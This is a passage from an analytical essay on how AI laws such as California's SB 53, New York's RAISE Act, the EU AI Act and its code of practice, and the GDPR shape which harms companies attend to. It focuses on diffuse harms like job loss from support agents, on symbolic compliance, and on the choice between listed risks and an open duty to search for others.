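An ordinary support agent probably won't count as high-risk. The amending regulation also explains that a system meant only for user assistance, service efficiency or automation isn't a safety component, so it can't qualify as high-risk on that basis. The Act's transparency duties do apply to support agents, including the requirement that people know they are dealing with AI. These duties have generally applied since August 2, 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

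| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it reaches | Diffuse harms it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Developers of the largest models, with the main duties on those earning over $500 million | None by name; job loss doesn't fit its definition of catastrophe |
| RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Developers of the largest models | None by name; its target is catastrophic harm |
| EU code, four named risks | Published; companies may sign | Providers of the most advanced models | Manipulation |
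| EU code, search for other risks | Published; companies may sign | The same providers | Several, including economic security, which might include job loss |
| AI Act, transparency | Mostly in force | Many agents that deal with people or generate content | Deception about whether something is AI |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Agents for certain uses, such as screening applicants | Discrimination and other harms to rights, but not a fall in vacancies |
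| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | In force | Agents that handle personal data under EU law | Loss of privacy |
| Consumer protection and other liability | In force | Most companies, including agent companies | Harms that fit a legal claim, which job loss seldom does |

The rules most likely to cover a diffuse harm apply to the companies furthest from the product. A model provider could assess economic security without knowing how a particular support agent affects hiring. The company that makes the agent knows more about that, but its duties mostly concern privacy, honesty and particular uses.

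### Whether regulation moves attention

Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies suggests that regulation is one of the better ways to win support for responsible AI work. Practitioners tell their managers that the work is required to operate in a regulated market, which is harder to refuse than a request based on personal ethics. Several studies found that this argument worked best in firms with established legal and compliance departments. A startup that sells agents may have neither. Even at IBM, where these departments are large, only 11 of the 35 developers mentioned regulatory penalties when ranking risks.

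Rules can have an effect before they apply. The prospect of regulation led companies to write policies, create specialist roles and set money aside. Some practitioners worked with people involved in drafting the AI Act so their tools would fit the coming requirements. The delay may weaken this effect. An executive who hired staff to meet the original August 2026 date could decide to wait next time, although Steptoe advises companies to use the extra time to prepare.

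Privacy is the best-documented example. In studies from 2019 to 2022, developers raised it as their main concern and attributed this to the GDPR and California's privacy law. European practitioners often traced their knowledge of privacy and security to the GDPR, whereas those in the United States and Britain more often learned about responsible AI from company policies and public debate. Privacy came first in all four surveys in the review that compared priorities, while fairness and transparency ranked high in some and low in others.

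This pattern is consistent with regulation directing attention, but it doesn't prove that the GDPR caused it. None of the evidence compares similar companies before and after the law. Europe also differs in other ways. One study traced ethical practices in Germany partly to the country's tradition of works councils, which give employees a say in company decisions. And the public may simply care a lot about privacy. In one survey, ordinary Americans gave it higher priority than AI practitioners did.

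Developers in the early studies paid attention to privacy, but they usually thought of it as a matter for software in general rather than for AI. Although the law had made privacy important to practitioners, a 2023 study found that they often lacked a basic understanding of techniques such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to data or results to protect individuals.

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is more recent evidence. The company stopped tracking persuasion three months before the EU code named harmful manipulation, then included manipulation in the framework it wrote to comply with the law. The timing suggests that the code made OpenAI return to a subject it had neglected. But OpenAI set no risk levels for manipulation, so the law seems to have changed which risks the company lists more than when it has to act on them.

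### Paperwork and neglected harms

Companies can satisfy a regulator without changing their products. Deng and colleagues call this symbolic compliance and point to Lauren Edelman's research on American anti-discrimination law. Employers responded to vague legal duties by building up personnel departments and formal procedures. Courts could accept these as evidence of care even when practices stayed the same. Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy.

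This can also weaken liability, because a company has reason to invest in forms if judges treat a risk officer and completed forms as evidence that it took care. Studies in the review found that organizations in regulated fields such as finance and health care made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave staff the expertise or support to do it. Meta's compulsory privacy reviews have continued for years, but outsiders still lack a good measure of what they change.

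Compliance also takes time from other work. In the first audit of the support team, compliance took four of the 30 person-days spent on risk. If a new law on cyberattacks raised that to ten and the total stayed the same, the team would have to take six days from other risk work. Clients would complain if it neglected reliability, so the two days for calls about hiring would be easy to cut. Nobody has measured how often this happens with AI laws, but it would fit Desai's finding about competing complaints.

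A rule meant to reduce one harm can also make another harder to investigate. All the health care studies in Deng and colleagues' review reported that privacy and compliance constraints made it difficult for developers to share internal data with clinicians. Limits on collecting demographic data made it harder to recruit people from marginalized groups to test products. These limits may well be worth having, but a legislature that considers only privacy will miss these effects.

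A law that covers one harm gives a company no reason to look for others. US law requires companies to report child exploitation material when they find it. OpenAI's investigators looked for this material but weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm, though there is no evidence that the reporting duty caused this neglect.

### A short list or an open duty

Legislators can name the risks that developers must assess, or they can require developers to look for risks the law doesn't name. SB 53 takes the first, narrower approach, and the EU code combines the two.

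A law that lists only a few risks is easier to enforce. If it requires developers to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, an official can ask to see the test, compare it with other companies' tests and check whether the developer acted on the result. A short list also lets a company hire the right specialists in advance and know when it has done enough, which matters when a violation can cost $1 million. Like OpenAI's list of tracked risks, it keeps developers from dividing their attention among too many risks.

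A list covers only the harms that somebody foresaw and got included. Sycophancy, for example, wasn't on OpenAI's list of launch tests when it was needed. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The Legislature left the definition of catastrophic risk out of that review, so the law's coverage of companies may keep up with the technology while its list of harms stays the same.

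Groups with more influence are also more likely to get their concerns onto a list. SB 53 gives labour organizations three of the 14 seats on a body that would plan a public computing cluster, if the state funds it, but no comparable role in deciding which risks developers assess.

An open-ended duty can cover harms that legislators didn't think of, and it makes a company responsible for risks it failed to notice. Signatories to the European Commission's code must consider relevant information from the AI Office and its panel of independent experts. If the AI Office published evidence that models were reducing entry-level hiring, signatories would have to consider it, even though job loss isn't one of the code's four named risks.

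But the company still runs the search. It can define a risk so that the risk doesn't count as systemic, or search briefly and find nothing. An official would struggle to prove that a different team would have found more, and a company could fairly object to being penalized for missing a risk nobody had described. Most of the companies Stelling and colleagues scored did very little to look for unknown risks, so an open duty would require them to do something they aren't yet good at.

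For a few named risks, a workable law could require tests, thresholds and an executive who can stop a release. For all other risks, it could require a yearly search and a public record of what the company considered, whom it asked and why it took no action. An official could then penalize a missing or dishonest record without proving that the company overlooked a particular harm. This follows Deng and colleagues' advice to make companies justify trade-offs and show how they act on the risks they identify.

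To help with job loss, the second part would have to cover companies that sell agents widely, however much computing power went into the underlying model. Small startups could be exempt. Larger sellers could report once a year how many tasks their agents completed without a person, for each kind of work, and a statistical office could compare the totals with hiring. Companies would object that these figures reveal their sales, so the office would have to keep each company's figures confidential and publish only totals. Economists would no longer have to guess where companies were using agents, though the figures wouldn't prove that anyone had lost a job to one. The engineer's employer would need to give somebody the time to collect the figures.
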